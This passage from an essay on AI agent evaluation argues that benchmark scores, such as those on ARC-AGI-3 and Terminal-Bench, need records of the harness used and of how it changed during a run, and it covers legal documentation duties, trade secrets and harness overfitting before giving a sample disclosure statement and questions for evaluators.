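The two scores probably also come from different games. The Strands agent played 25 games, and Karten and colleagues give 25 as the size of the public set, while ARC Prize uses private games for its verified scores. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but anyone can study them and adjust a harness to them. The post doesn't give the number of attempts, but it links to the harness's code, so other people can try to repeat the result.

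Chance could affect ARC Prize's verified scores because each is based on a single run, which may cost at most $10,000. Outside teams that want a verified score must submit software that runs in under 12 hours without manual help. This prevents an operator from stepping in when the agent gets stuck, but the time limit also excludes any ten-day run.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard names the harness beside the model. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the leaderboard's entries for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores ranging from 58.0% in the Claude Code harness to 79.8% in ForgeCode. The harness name alone doesn't identify what was run, because a vendor can release seven versions in two weeks. *Position* argues that leaderboards should require the harness version, a hash of the environment, the task set version, and at least one comparison in which something other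 than the model varies.

Other evaluators use one harness for every model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and SWE-bench Pro has a standard harness in which the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, so readers still need to know which harness a score came from.

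All these practices assume that each score comes from one harness. Leaderboard operators could extend them to runs whose harness changed partway through by asking for the harness version at the start and end, and a list of the changes in between. They could then show these runs in a separate category, as ARC Prize does with results from its two harnesses.

### What the law requires

Gertler and colleagues examined AI laws in the European Union, South Korea, Colorado and California. They found documentation duties that can cover parts of a harness, but no common format for recording which harness was in use.

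The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of documentation. For high-risk AI systems, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that covers how the components fit together, how the developer tested the system, and which changes the developer planned in advance. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. An agent that plays Pokémon is not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably is, and a change plan and a provenance log could supply some of the information required for it. The Act does not set a standard way to record who edited a prompt during a test and who approved the edit.

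Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document certain automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 set transparency or reporting rules for other groups of systems and companies. The laws apply from different dates, so a company needs to check which duties already cover its agent.

Gertler and colleagues expect more pressure from leaderboards and large buyers, which can refuse a result or product that has no harness record. They see a precedent in software security, where a US executive order formalized lists of a program's components. Those lists are incomplete, but they made it possible to audit where software comes from.

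### Trade secrets, gaming and the burden on readers

Companies may object that a detailed record would reveal trade secrets, such as a system prompt that can take months to write. Gertler and colleagues would let a company publish hashes of its files and show the files themselves only to authorized reviewers. Everyone else could still use the hashes to see whether a prompt had changed during the run. A team can also publish a hash of its change plan before the run, so that nobody can rewrite the plan afterwards without detection.

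Hashes don't hide information that is easy to guess. If a setting can only be low, medium or high, an outsider can hash all three words and see which one matches. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to the setting before hashing it and sharing the string only with reviewers.

He et al. would let companies describe secret parts in general terms, as long as they say what they withheld. A general description is less satisfactory for changes made during a run, because "we improved the instructions" could mean a general reminder to save work or the answer to the hardest problem. Someone outside the team should read the withheld text and state whether it was a repair, a new tool or a task-specific hint.

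Disclosure may also make benchmarks easier to game, because people who know how a successful harness worked can build one that does well on the same tasks and badly everywhere else. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Hiding the harness wouldn't have made the 97.1% more meaningful, so it's better to publish the harness and keep some tasks private. ARC Prize does this for outside submissions, and for ARC-AGI-3 it accepts a new score only if the results on public and private games are within 15 points of each other.

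A team can also choose the harness that most favors its own model and then describe that harness honestly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* concedes that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Reporting how many harnesses the team tried would help, as would a second result from a harness it didn't choose.

Storing the records takes fairly little space. Masters and colleagues' published records take up about 91 kilobytes per run for τ-bench and 4 megabytes for a set of multi-agent systems, although a ten-day run would need much more. I think the burden on readers is a more serious problem. Few people will open a log with thousands of model calls, and someone choosing a model for their company shouldn't have to. A short statement beside the score can give most readers what they need, with links to the configuration and the full log for anyone who wants to check the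 result. If the log contains private data, the evaluators can publish a redacted copy and list what they removed, as rollout cards require.

It is still unclear how much work these records take to write. He and colleagues haven't tested which of their fields are too much work to fill in, or which ones readers need. Even a complete record can describe a badly designed evaluation.

### A model disclosure statement

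Here is a statement for an invented ten-day run of the database agent:

> Model M, version 2026-10-02, moved all 84 tables to the new database and passed every hidden test in a 240-hour development run. This was our third attempt. We abandoned the first two after crashes at hours 31 and 58. The run started in harness H 2.3, which changed three times. At hour 71, a restart installed harness version 2.4, which shortens long outputs. Nobody had approved the update, and we didn't notice it until hour 90. At hour 130, after 30 hours without progress, the operator added a debugging tool, with approval from someone who hadn't seen the score. At hour 188, the agent wrote a script to check its edits, which the change plan allowed. The three attempts cost $16,450 and took 22 staff hours. The result shows that M can finish this task with this help. We have not run the task from the start in the final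 harness. The log is public, and auditors can request the prompts.

From the longer statement, a reader can count one success in three attempts, or one in one if the crashes were unrelated to the agent. They can also see that the agent got past its longest stall only after the operator stepped in, and that the evaluators were wrong about their own harness for 19 hours. "Model M completes a ten-day database migration" would also be true of this run, but it would leave out the two abandoned attempts and everything that changed.

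When a result comes without such a statement, a reader can ask the evaluators:

- Which model version and harness version were in use at the start, and which at the end?
- What changed in between, including vendor updates and anything the agent changed itself?
- How would you know if something had changed without your noticing?
- How many attempts did you start, and how does the score count the ones that crashed or that you abandoned?
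- Who decided when to help the agent, and had they seen how it was scoring?
- Has the final harness ever completed the task from the beginning without further changes?
- If you are comparing two models, did both get the same help, or the same rule for when to help?
- Can someone outside your team see the log?
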